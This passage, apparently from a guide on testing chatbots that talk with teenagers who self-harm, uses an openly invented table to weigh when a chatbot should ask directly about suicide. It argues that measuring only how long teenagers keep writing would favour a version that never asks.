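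Timing matters as well. A counsellor who has an hour with a client can wait for a good moment to ask, but a teenager can leave a chat after any message. Suppose 100 teenagers who self-harm talk to each of three versions of a chatbot, with these invented results:

| Version | Answered the question about suicide | Still writing after ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in its first reply | 80 | 70 |
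| Asks in its fifth reply | 65 | 80 |
| Never asks | 0 | 85 |

A company that measured only how long teenagers kept writing would choose the version that never asks. The choice between the other two is harder, because the teenagers who stay may tell the chatbot more. When a teenager has said outright that she hurts herself, the first version is better because more teenagers answer, and sooner. If the sign is vaguer, such as "today was awful", the chatbot can reasonably start by asking what happened, as long as it asks about suicide if the answer is worrying.

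The tester should therefore pass the kind conversation for support and fail it for not asking about suicide. The developer can then keep the warm opening and add one question: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"
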